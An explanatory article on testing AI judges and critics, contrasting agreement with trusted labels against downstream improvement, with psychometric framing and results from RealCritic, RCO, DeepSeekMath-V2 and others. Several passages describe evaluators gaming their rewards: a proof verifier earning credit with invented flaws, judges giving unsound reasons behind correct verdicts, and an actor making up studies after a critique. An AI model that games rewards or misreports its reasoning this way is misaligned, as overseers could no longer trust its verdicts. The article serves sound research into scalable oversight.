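# Validating AI evaluators by downstream consequences instead of by accuracy

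## AI judges, critics and the two ways of testing them

An AI judge is a trained model that scores, ranks or accepts outputs, usually those of other AI models. Researchers began using large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) as a cheaper substitute for human graders, and the practice spread quickly. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), by 2025 judges were also labelling data and helping to train new models, but research on whether their verdicts measured the right thing had not kept up.

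An examiner can test an AI judge in two ways. One is to compare its verdicts with labels that people already trust, and the other is to use the judge and see whether outputs get better. The two tests often give the same result. When they don't, the choice between them matters a good deal, because people increasingly want judges for work they cannot check themselves.

A judge gives a verdict, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two outputs. Many judges also give a rationale, but the reasons they state may not be what produced the verdict. A critic is a judge that also writes a critique, which explains what is wrong with the output and how to fix it. The actor is the model that writes the output being judged and revises it after reading the critique. One model can fill every role by writing an answer, criticising it and revising it.

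### What an evaluator is for

The simplest way to use an evaluator is best-of-N selection, in which the actor writes many outputs and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. An evaluator can also guide revision. The critic points out a fault and the actor tries again, sometimes for several rounds. A third use is to supply the reward in training. The judge's score replaces a human score, and training adjusts the actor to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers call a judge used this way a reward model.

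*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that judges mathematical proofs. Human experts graded a set of proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts', so if it scored a proof 0.5 and the experts had graded it 1, the reward was 0.5. The team then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

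The finished system used selection and revision on hard problems. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then kept the proofs with the best average scores. It paired each of these with eight of its assessments, preferring those that reported a fault, and wrote a new proof from each pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 assessments, for up to 16 rounds. By that stage a single model was both writing and assessing the proofs. On the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard American undergraduate mathematics contest, the system scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human entrant. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the score does not depend on the verifier's own assessments. However, the score is for the whole system and does not isolate the verifier's contribution.

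Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong verdict in selection discards one good output, but in training, the same kind of error repeated over thousands of outputs teaches the actor to produce whatever scores well.

### One critique, tested twice

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a short worked example. Shawn mows a lawn in 24 minutes, and Dennis and Edward each take 48. How many lawns can the three of them mow in two hours if they work together?

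In step 3 of its solution, the actor calculates how many lawns each person can finish alone in 120 minutes. Dennis and Edward get 120 ÷ 48 = 2.5 each, which the actor rounds down to 2 because it does not count unfinished lawns. Shawn gets 120 ÷ 24 = 5. Step 4 adds these to get 2 + 2 + 5 = 9.

The model then critiques the solution, accepting the divisions but rejecting the rounding in step 3, because the three are working together and partial progress counts towards the total. In the revision, it adds the rates (1/48 + 1/48 + 1/24 = 1/12 of a lawn per minute) and gets 10 lawns in 120 minutes.

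To test the critic's accuracy, someone who understands the problem checks whether step 3 was wrong. It was, because the two half-lawns make a whole one. Over many critiques, accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a trusted label of this kind. To test the critic's usefulness, someone compares the answers before and after the critique. The answer changed from 9, which was wrong, to 10, which is right, so this critique helped. Usefulness is how much the critic improves outputs, and researchers commonly measure it as the rise in the share of correct answers from the first attempt to the revised one.

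The accuracy test can be done without any revision at all. The usefulness test can be done without anyone reading the critique.

Researchers use different names for these two qualities. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call them discriminability and helpfulness, while *RefCritic* (2025) calls them judgment accuracy and refinement effectiveness. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), human raters used one set of guidelines to compare critiques and another to compare revised answers.

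A critique can pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one. The top left case below is the real exchange, and the others are invented variations on it.

| | The revised answer is better | The revised answer is no better |
|---|---|---|
| **The critique is true** | The critic faults the rounding in step 3. The actor counts the half-lawns, and 9 becomes 10, which is right. | The critic faults the rounding in step 3 but advises rounding up. The actor adds 3 + 3 + 5, and 9 becomes 11, which is still wrong. |
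| **The critique is false** | The critic faults the addition in step 4, which is sound. The actor reworks the whole problem, drops the rounding on the way, and 9 becomes 10. | The actor's first answer is 10, which is right. The critic objects that half-mown lawns do not count, and 10 becomes 9. |

Mixed cases do occur, in which only the verdict or only the revision is correct. Xi and colleagues show a critic, trained up to that point only to give correct verdicts, that detected an error but gave such poor advice that the revision was also wrong. They also collected 600 critiques that had led an actor from a wrong answer to a right one, and had GPT-4o grade them against reference solutions. GPT-4o found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them. The other 23 or so misjudged the answer but were still followed by a correct revision, though some of these may be GPT-4o's own grading mistakes. Because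 the sample contains only successful revisions, it can't be used to estimate how often a false critique does harm.

A false critique might help by getting the actor to look again. *ReCrit* (2026) describes two science questions on which a user asked a model to verify its reasoning without naming a flaw. The model, which had been trained for this situation, changed its wrong answer to the one in the benchmark's key. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports that feedback consisting only of "right" or "wrong" was enough for models to solve some problems on which four earlier attempts had failed. Getting the actor to look again is dangerous when its first answer was already right, which is how the bottom right case arises.

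Usefulness also depends on which model receives the critique. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had one model criticise another's work step by step on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. A weak actor went from 11.7% correct to 70.0% with help from a much stronger critic. In another pairing, the actor scored 90.2% alone and never scored above 80.0% with a slightly stronger critic. These are single runs on thirty problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the first actor's gain and the second's loss is large.

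### Reliability, construct and validity

People who design school exams had to ask what a score means long before anyone built AI judges, and their terms apply well to AI judges.

Suppose a school gives its 14-year-olds an algebra test to decide who is ready for the next course. The construct is the quality the test should measure, in this case skill in algebra. Nobody can see that skill directly, so teachers infer it from the answers.

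The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines reliability as the degree to which scores stay consistent when the measurement is repeated. A pupil should get about the same mark on an equivalent paper a week later, and a script should get about the same mark from a different teacher. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) treats disagreement between qualified markers as a source of error in the scores. Reliability is usually expressed as a number between 0 and 1. At 0.7, a conventional minimum, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between pupils and the rest is noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same threshold to AI judges and recommends checking it before comparing a judge's scores with human ones.

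Validity concerns what the scores mean. The mainstream definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, was produced jointly by three American associations for educational research, psychology and measurement. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines the term as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. The same test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The algebra test might be a good guide to who should take the next course and a bad guide to which teacher deserves a raise. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, observes that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate, and rival definitions differ on whether validity includes the effects of using a test.

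A test can be reliable without being valid. If the algebra questions are written as long, difficult paragraphs, a pupil who is strong in algebra but weak in reading will get a low mark every time, because the test partly measures reading. Psychometricians, who specialise in mental and educational measurement, call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct (what the test is meant to measure). If the test covers only the straight-line equations in the syllabus, the fault is construct underrepresentation.

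Noise in a test's scores limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate for it. The test's correlation with an outside measure of success can be no higher than the square root of the test's reliability, even if the outside measure is perfectly reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, whose observed correlation can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63, however strong the true relationship.

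For a judge of proofs, the construct might be correctness. A judge that gives the same proof a different score each time has a reliability problem. One that consistently gives longer proofs higher scores has a validity problem, which running it again will not expose. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with some edits that left the construct unchanged, such as changes of register, and other small edits that altered it. Human annotators established which way a verdict should move. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when they should but only 0.319 for changing their verdicts when they should, a weakness that a consistency check alone would have missed.

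Matching verdicts to labels is better than checking consistency, but it is still only one kind of evidence among several. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe relying on a labelled dataset alone as using "a single, very narrow definition of validity". They list seven kinds of evidence, including whether the measurements predict things outside the test that should be related to the construct, and what happens when people use the measurements.

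### When trusted labels run short

This matters because labels are not always available. Anyone with a pencil can work out the answer to the lawn problem, but a long proof in a specialised field may have few competent readers, each of whom needs days to check it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard even for the people supervising.

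While building their verifier, Shao and colleagues found that labelling by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with labels from repeated automatic checks. Spot checks against expert opinion gave good results. Labelled critiques are expensive to collect and usually come from a stronger supervisor, as Xi and colleagues point out, but there is no stronger model to supervise the strongest one in existence.

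Human labels also have problems. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers used one popular set of human ratings of summaries to check AI judges on fluency. The human raters had compared several summaries at once on a five-point scale, but the later studies used three-point, ten-point or hundred-point scales, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency. This makes it hard to say what a judge's agreement with the human ratings means. Wallach and colleagues note that for more abstract qualities, no directly observable label exists on which everyone would agree.

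Testing a judge by its results still requires somebody to recognise a better output. Results can seem more reliable than verdicts because a program runs or crashes, and anyone can compare a final number with an answer key without following the reasoning. They may also seem to be the only evidence left when nobody can check the verdicts. But Tang and colleagues chose tasks with clear final answers so that they could score the corrections, and in the lawn problem, someone who knows that the answer is 10 can easily work out that step 3 was wrong. The hard cases are those where people can observe some result but have no independent way to check the judge.

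Suppose nobody can check a judge's verdicts, but outputs keep improving when people use the judge. One view is that the improvement is evidence that the verdicts are sound, much as a doctor's record of recoveries is evidence for the diagnoses. The opposing view is that the improvement is evidence only that using the judge helps, which could be true even if its critiques are false. The question is which of these conclusions the results support, and under what conditions.

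## Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

In the lawn problem, the answer of 9 was wrong because of the rounding in step 3. Suppose a critic rejects that answer because of the addition in step 4, which is correct. An accuracy test counts the verdict as correct because the answer was wrong, but the rationale shows that the critic missed the mistake.

A rationale is sound when the flaws it names exist and are serious enough to justify the verdict. Unsound rationales do harm when an actor has to revise its work, because it will try to fix the wrong thing. A judge that reaches correct verdicts for unsound reasons on problems people can check may also reach incorrect verdicts on problems nobody can check.

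### The human check in RealCritic

Some benchmarks for AI critics judge a whole critique by its verdict. CriticBench, for example, counts a critique as good if its verdict on a solution matches the answer key. Tang and colleagues tested this approach before building their own benchmark, which scores critics by the corrections they produce. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique attempted solutions to 100 of CriticBench's mathematics problems, then asked graduate students in technical subjects to rate the critiques with access to the reference solutions.

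Even when the critic correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong, the raters marked its critique as low quality if the critic missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed to have found an error in one of the steps of a right one.

| | High quality | Low quality | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| **Wrong verdict** | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
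| **All critiques** | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

The critic's accuracy was 81.3%, but 32% of the critiques with the right verdict were low quality (26.0 ÷ 81.3). Accepting every critique whose verdict was right would have passed 86% of the low-quality critiques (26.0 ÷ 30.1). The paper's introduction understates this share as about 30%. Roughly 30% is the share of passed critiques that were low quality.

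Raters gave a high rating to 78% (14.6 ÷ 18.7) of the critiques with wrong verdicts, compared with 68% of those with right verdicts. The difference comes from the rating rules. When the verdict was wrong, raters marked a critique down only if its analysis contradicted its own verdict, for example by confirming every step and then rejecting the solution. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution and then called the solution correct got a high rating. The 78% therefore measures self-consistency and is not evidence that these critiques were true or would have helped anyone. This problem does not affect the 32% of right-verdict critiques that missed a high rating, although with one critic and 100 problems that figure could easily be off by several points.

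### Why a two-way choice is easy to get right

A judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect", or that picks the better of two responses, has two options, so it will choose the right one about half the time by luck even if its reasoning is bad.

Suppose a hypothetical judge reasons soundly on 60% of cases and guesses on the other 40%. It gets half of its guesses right, so its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts (20 out of every 80) are lucky. If a model that guesses equally often has to produce a number instead, and each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, guessing raises its accuracy only from 60% to 60.04%, and fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers are lucky.

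*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in real models. For the numerical task, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared solutions to 500 mathematics problems with reference solutions. The paper reports that mismatches between the answer and the reasoning were extremely rare. For the two-way task, models chose the better of two responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with the raters' written reasons. Critiques were flawed in 26.10% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% of those by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model built for judging.

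In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares two responses on the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one, but its critique describes both as factually correct and the winner as better structured. The human rater preferred the winner because the other response contained historical errors.

The authors defined bad reasoning differently in the two tasks, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of having two options. In the preference task, a critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so a judge could lose credit for making a good point that the human had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques. The authors tested several versions of this comparison on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, and the version using F1 (a standard overlap score) on the main points agreed with their labels 92% of the time. Some of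 the 26% to 44% is therefore probably measurement error, but an error rate of this size would not explain all of it.

On this measure, wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. This is the reverse of the 78% result in RealCritic, which makes sense because the standard here was a human's reasons rather than the critic's own verdict.

Numerical answers can also be right by accident. Tang and colleagues quote a very small model's answer to the question of how many digits 1/2¹⁰ has after the decimal point. The model's stated method, "multiplying the base by the number of digits in the base", makes no sense, but its answer, 10, is correct. Small whole numbers are easier to get right by chance than long ones. Shao and colleagues cite such lucky errors as one reason for grading whole proofs instead of final answers.

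A large range of possible answers makes a lucky guess less likely only for the model solving the problem. A judge of the same solution still has to say "correct" or "incorrect", which is why the critic in RealCritic could be right so often on mathematics while missing the actual mistakes. Teams that train models to solve problems often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones, but they cannot do this with a comparison of two responses, because the task is to choose between them.

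### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons point by point. They used GPT-5 to split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, keeping concrete observations and dropping general impressions and repeats. They then kept only the comparisons with three to seven points.

Each judge had to list five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Another model paired the judge's reasons with the human reasons and scored each pair from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). It could use each reason only once, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could not match several human reasons. The score for one comparison is the total for the best possible pairing divided by the number of human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average of these scores over all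 comparisons.

In their worked example, a user wants adverts of no more than 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. A human expert preferred response B and made four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts.
- Response A goes over the character limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

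OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, citing its "Under 100 Characters" heading, its emoji and its clear label for each option. It did not check the actual lengths, and it matched none of the four points. The larger o3 also chose B and matched three of the four, for a score of 0.75, but an accuracy test gives both models full marks.

The pattern held across the benchmark. Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but very different consistency. The strongest models scored only about 0.4 on consistency, meaning they recovered roughly two in five of the points humans made.

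These scores barely changed when a different model did the matching. The ranking of the judges was also similar on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different human raters (a rank correlation of 0.85). But the scores measure overlap with human reasons, not whether a judge's reasons are true. A judge gets no credit for noticing a real fault that the human missed, and an invented fault takes up only one of its five places. Two careful people would not write identical lists either, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were false. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret, because both models were compared with the same human lists.

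Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that training can make a judge's verdicts more accurate but its reasons less sound. When they rewarded a judge only for choosing the response that humans had preferred, its verdicts matched human ones more often, but its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. They call this "deceptive alignment", a term that more often refers to a model hiding its real goals. The results can be explained more simply, because a judge rewarded only for its verdict gets no extra reward for the extra work of checking carefully.

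### Checking whether the named flaws are real

For a difficult proof, there may be no human reasons to compare with the evaluator's. Shao and colleagues found another way to check the reasons given by their proof verifier. Its original reward depended on its score, not on the flaws it listed. If experts had graded a proof 0, the verifier could receive the full reward of 1 by also scoring it 0, even if the fatal error it listed did not exist.

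To address this, they added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws existed and whether they justified the score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. A correct score of 0 supported by an invented error now earns 1 × 0 = 0, and a correct score with a partly justified analysis earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

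On proofs held back from training, the extra training raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this improvement. However, the grades came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the training reward. Some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, and only new grades from human experts could show how much.

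The DeepSeek team reports that checking a flaw someone has already named is easier than finding one. That may depend on the task and on training. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether each of their 49 hand-labelled critiques was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. DeepSeek's checker, by contrast, was trained on expert grades, and a missing step in a proof is more clear-cut than a weakness in a chatbot's reply.

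Checking the flaws a judge reports also doesn't reveal the ones it misses. If the verifier wrongly passes a proof, there is no objection to examine. When the team labelled new proofs automatically, it addressed this by running the verifier many times on each proof. For every analysis that reported a flaw, the team used the votes of several meta-verifications to decide whether to uphold it. The team gave the proof the lowest score from any analysis if enough of the analyses with that score were upheld. It gave full marks only if no reported flaw was upheld, and it discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Repetition helps when the verifier detects a flaw only one time in ten, but not when it never detects the flaw.

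### Changing the work to see whether the verdict moves

A more basic limit of reading rationales is that the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. A judge could list excellent reasons and still choose an answer because it is longer. The editing test Chen and colleagues ran avoids this problem because it uses only the verdict. They use "invariance" to mean that the verdict stays the same under harmless edits, and "sensitivity" to mean that it changes when an edit changes the construct.

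Both parts are necessary. A judge that gives everything the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores 0 for invariance and 1 for sensitivity. Averaging the two scores would give both useless judges 0.5, so the authors report them separately.

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In one example, the original claim is that a method may improve performance in a particular river basin. An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or make it firmer by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". Harmless edits changed only the register, word order or formatting. Three annotators compared the sentences without knowing which had been edited, and the experiment used only edits that most annotators agreed had the intended effect.

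Some judges are simply quicker than others to change a verdict. To compare them fairly, the authors asked each judge for a graded score and set its cut-off so that it held steady on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those settings, the seven judges averaged the 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity given earlier. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, moved on 0.561 of the edits that should have changed its verdict, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, on 0.093. Averages for some of the edits show where the judges did worst:

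| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 0.029 |
| Different register | No | 0.053 |
| Different word order | No | 0.084 |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 0.210 |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | Yes | 0.235 |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 0.379 |
| Changing "some" to "all" | Yes | 0.445 |

Several of the seven judges were small, cheap models, and the experiment tested only one construct, claims that go beyond their evidence. Stronger judges might do much better, and the same judges might do better on another task. A judge may also detect a change that is too small to alter its score. The experiment provides little evidence about length, because the annotators could not agree on whether edits that padded or elaborated a sentence had preserved its meaning, and those edits were dropped. Even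 so, human readers could recognise the remaining changes, and the judges missed about two thirds of them.

### How well surface features predict the labels

A judge with this weakness can still score well on a benchmark if the benchmark's labels are partly predictable from surface features. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simple predictor that used only features such as character patterns, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Given two responses, it predicted which one the benchmark labeled as better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

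Of the four public benchmarks, the predictor scored lowest on RM-Bench, whose designers wrote each pair in several styles. It matched 54.7% of the labels there, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench was supposed to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones. In the released data, a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time, so the control seems to have reversed the length bias without removing it.

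The predictor's success does not prove that AI judges rely on the same features. People may also have been voting partly for length itself on MT-Bench, and the authors could not separate the two explanations. But the result does change how much a given accuracy score is worth. A judge that matches 67% of the MT-Bench votes has done no better than a program that cannot understand the answers. A judge that matches 85% beats that program by about 18 points, compared with 35 points over guessing.

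## Measuring a critique by the improvement it produces

A usefulness test measures the improvement a critique produces, so nobody has to judge whether the critique's reasons are sound. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes one because comparing a critique with a human-written reference does not fully show whether an actor could use it.

A critic's measured usefulness depends on who revises the answer, what the revision is compared with and who makes the comparison. Changing any of these can make a critic that had seemed useful show no benefit.

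### Critique utility

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* gives an exact definition. Let y₀ be the actor's original answer, c a critique of it, and y a revision that the actor writes after reading c. The utility of the critique is the probability that a judge prefers the revision:

U(c) = P(y is preferred to y₀)

An actor's output is partly random, so the same critique can lead to a good revision one time and a bad one the next. The actor therefore wrote five revisions for each critique. A judge compared each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped in case it favoured whichever answer came first. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critique's utility is the average of the ten results. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of (7 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

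This definition ignores the size of the improvement. A critique that always gets a misplaced comma fixed can have a utility of 1, while one that greatly improves a terrible answer half the time, and otherwise changes nothing, has a utility of 0.75.

Refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO) is the training method built on this definition. Its training data included 8,000 answers from four Llama models, covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. Each critic in training wrote four critiques of every answer, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct made the resulting 40 comparisons per answer. Training then moved the critic towards the critiques with higher utility, without checking at any stage whether they were true. The training target multiplies each critique's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/0.1), where U is the critique's utility, so a critique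 with a utility of 0.8 gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over one with a utility of 0.6.

For comparison, other copies of the same critics were trained on direct preferences, for which the same Qwen model picked the better of two critiques of an answer without seeing any revisions. The final test used 2,500 new prompts and five actors, with GPT-4 as the judge. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems with known answers, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with automated tests. These are the results for the smallest critic, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with utilities multiplied by 100.

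| | Utility | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct | MBPP, % passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original answers** | – | 42.1 | 17.1 | 35.8 |
| **Revised with no critique** | 72.6 | 54.4 | 22.9 | 37.2 |
| **Untrained critic** | 70.8 | 48.9 | 19.7 | 36.2 |
| **Critic trained on direct preferences** | 72.3 | 55.3 | 20.5 | 36.4 |
| **Critic trained with RCO** | 81.1 | 64.3 | 24.2 | 39.7 |

RCO raised the critic's utility from 70.8 to 81.1, while training on direct preferences raised it only to 72.3. But actors that revised their own answers without a critique scored 72.6, so the untrained critic was slightly worse than no critic and the one trained on direct preferences was about equal to none. The better estimate of what RCO's critiques added is therefore 8.5 points, the gap between 72.6 and 81.1. Even that gap does not show which part of a critique improved the answers, since a critic can also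 help by giving away the answer.

The last three columns do not depend on GPT-4's judgments. RCO led in all of them, although its margin over revising with no critique was large only on GSM8K. On the utility test's code prompts, which came from MBPP, the RCO critic had a utility of 72.5, so GPT-4 usually preferred the revised program. Yet the share of programs passing their tests rose by only about four points. Both figures may be right, since a program can improve and still fail a test, but a reader who saw only the utility score would expect far more working code.

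### What human raters preferred

Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers and the revisions that followed them. They preferred the RCO critique in 38% of cases and the critique from direct-preference training in 29.5%, with the rest tied. The gap was wider for the revised answers, at 47.5% against 27%. In mathematics and code, the students clearly preferred both the RCO critiques and the resulting revisions. In dialogue, they preferred the other critic's critiques and, by a smaller margin, the revisions that followed, though each task had only 40 answers.

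The pattern reversed in a comparison with a much larger untrained critic, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Raters preferred the RCO critiques by 66% to 15.5%, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 43% to 23.5%. Evidently, how much people like a critique doesn't reliably predict how much it will help.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. The critic trained on direct preferences told an actor to cite academic studies. A careful reader might approve of that advice, but the actor had no studies to hand and made them up. According to the paper, this critic tended to write fuller analyses with vaguer suggestions.

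Pairs of raters also agreed more often about revisions (73.5% to 79.5% of cases) than about critiques (58.5% to 63%). This is a practical reason to measure a critique by the improvement it produces, because scores are less noisy when raters agree.

RCO also made the critics more accurate as judges, although the training never rewarded correct verdicts. All five RCO critics improved on RewardBench. The smallest critic's score rose from 59.5% to 67.1%, while direct-preference training lowered it to 55.8%. Usefulness and accuracy rose together in this experiment, but rewarding results does not always improve accuracy.

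### The same critique with a different actor

The figures above are averages over five actors, and the results varied widely between them. The strongest actor, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, scored 87.5 for utility when it revised without a critique. It scored 81.5 with critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter critic and 92.1 with critiques from the same critic after RCO. The weakest actor scored 58.7 without a critique, and even the untrained critic improved its score.

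Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied one role at a time on writing tasks. First they kept the original answer and the actor fixed and used larger critics. A judge that never saw the revisions rated their critiques as better, but on average the revisions hardly improved. Then they kept the critique fixed and used a larger actor, which followed the critique more closely and improved the answer more.

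They conclude that usefulness depends on the pairing of critic and actor, not on the critique alone. The first experiment supports this well, but the second is harder to interpret because a larger actor would probably improve a smaller one's answer regardless of the critique. Any report of measured utility should still name the actor, since the result may not hold for a different one.

### Scoring the corrected answer

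RealCritic, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, uses an answer key instead of the judge's preference. The critic must check a solution step by step, stop at the first error and rewrite the solution from that point. The critic's score is the share of its final answers that match the key. In the lawn problem, the critique of step 3 earns credit because the corrected solution's answer, 10, matches the key.

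Here the critic also writes the correction, so there is no separate actor. This removes any doubt about whether the actor understood the critique, but it mixes skill at criticism with skill at solving problems. A critic could ignore the solution, work out the answer afresh and present the result as a correction. Tang and colleagues checked for this, and when experts read 100 of the critiques, 98% followed the required procedure. But the experts could see only what the critic wrote, so a critic that solved the problem first and then wrote a critique to fit would still pass.

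Five of the benchmark's eight question sets are in mathematics, and the other three are multiple-choice, mostly in science. When a model criticises other models' work, about half of the solutions it receives are already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. When a model criticises its own work, the result is compared with its first attempt. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the eight sets.

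| Model | First attempt | After criticising its own work | After criticising others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| **Mistral Large** | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B-Math** | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models did worse after criticising their own work, with the largest loss being 5.1 points. Only o1-mini improved, by 3.3 points, and it was the only one of the six built to reason at length before answering. All six models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

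Some of the averages depend heavily on one or two sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, which accounts for nearly all of its average loss. Much of o1-mini's gain came from two sets on which its first attempts were oddly poor. It began at 68.1% on one set of school science questions, where the other models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. Part of its gain may therefore come from fixing a problem with its first attempts, such as the format of the answers.

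Every model improved on the 50% baseline when it criticised other models' work, by between 5.1 and 15.6 points, but that baseline is low. GPT-4o scored 55.1% when it was given other models' solutions and 58.6% when it solved the problems from scratch. Both Qwen models also did better from scratch, and Llama did about equally well. For these four, discarding the solutions and having the critic solve the problems would have worked at least as well. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini got more right by criticising than by solving.

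Tang and colleagues also gave three of the models a separate set of solutions that were all wrong. Llama corrected 41.5% of them. If it corrected wrong solutions at the same rate in the main test, it kept only about 70% of the right ones, because (70 + 41.5) ÷ 2 is roughly its score of 55.8. The same calculation gives 75% and 80% for the two Qwen models. These are rough estimates, since the two sets of wrong solutions differ, but they suggest that much of what the critics gained by correcting wrong solutions was lost when they spoiled right ones.

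### Repairs and new mistakes

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe this trade-off with two probabilities. One, which they write as p_cc, is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after a round of critique and revision. The other, p_cw, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If a is the share of correct answers before the round, the share afterwards is:

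a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

Suppose an actor starts at 60%, correct answers stay correct with probability 0.95, and the actor repairs wrong ones with probability 0.15. After one round, accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63. After two it is 65.4%, and after five about 70%. The gains shrink because each round leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. Accuracy levels off where the two balance, at

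p_cw ÷ (1 − p_cc + p_cw) = 0.15 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 75%

A second critic leads to twice as many repairs as the first, but it also causes more correct answers to become wrong. A correct answer stays correct with probability 0.80, and a wrong one is repaired with probability 0.30. Accuracy after one round is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as before. It stays there in later rounds because the long-run accuracy, 0.30 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30), is also 0.60. Someone who counted only the repairs would choose this critic over the first.

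The first pair of numbers is realistic. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) measured Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticises and revises its own work. Self-Refine kept 95.5% of right answers and repaired 17.3% of wrong ones, raising accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%.

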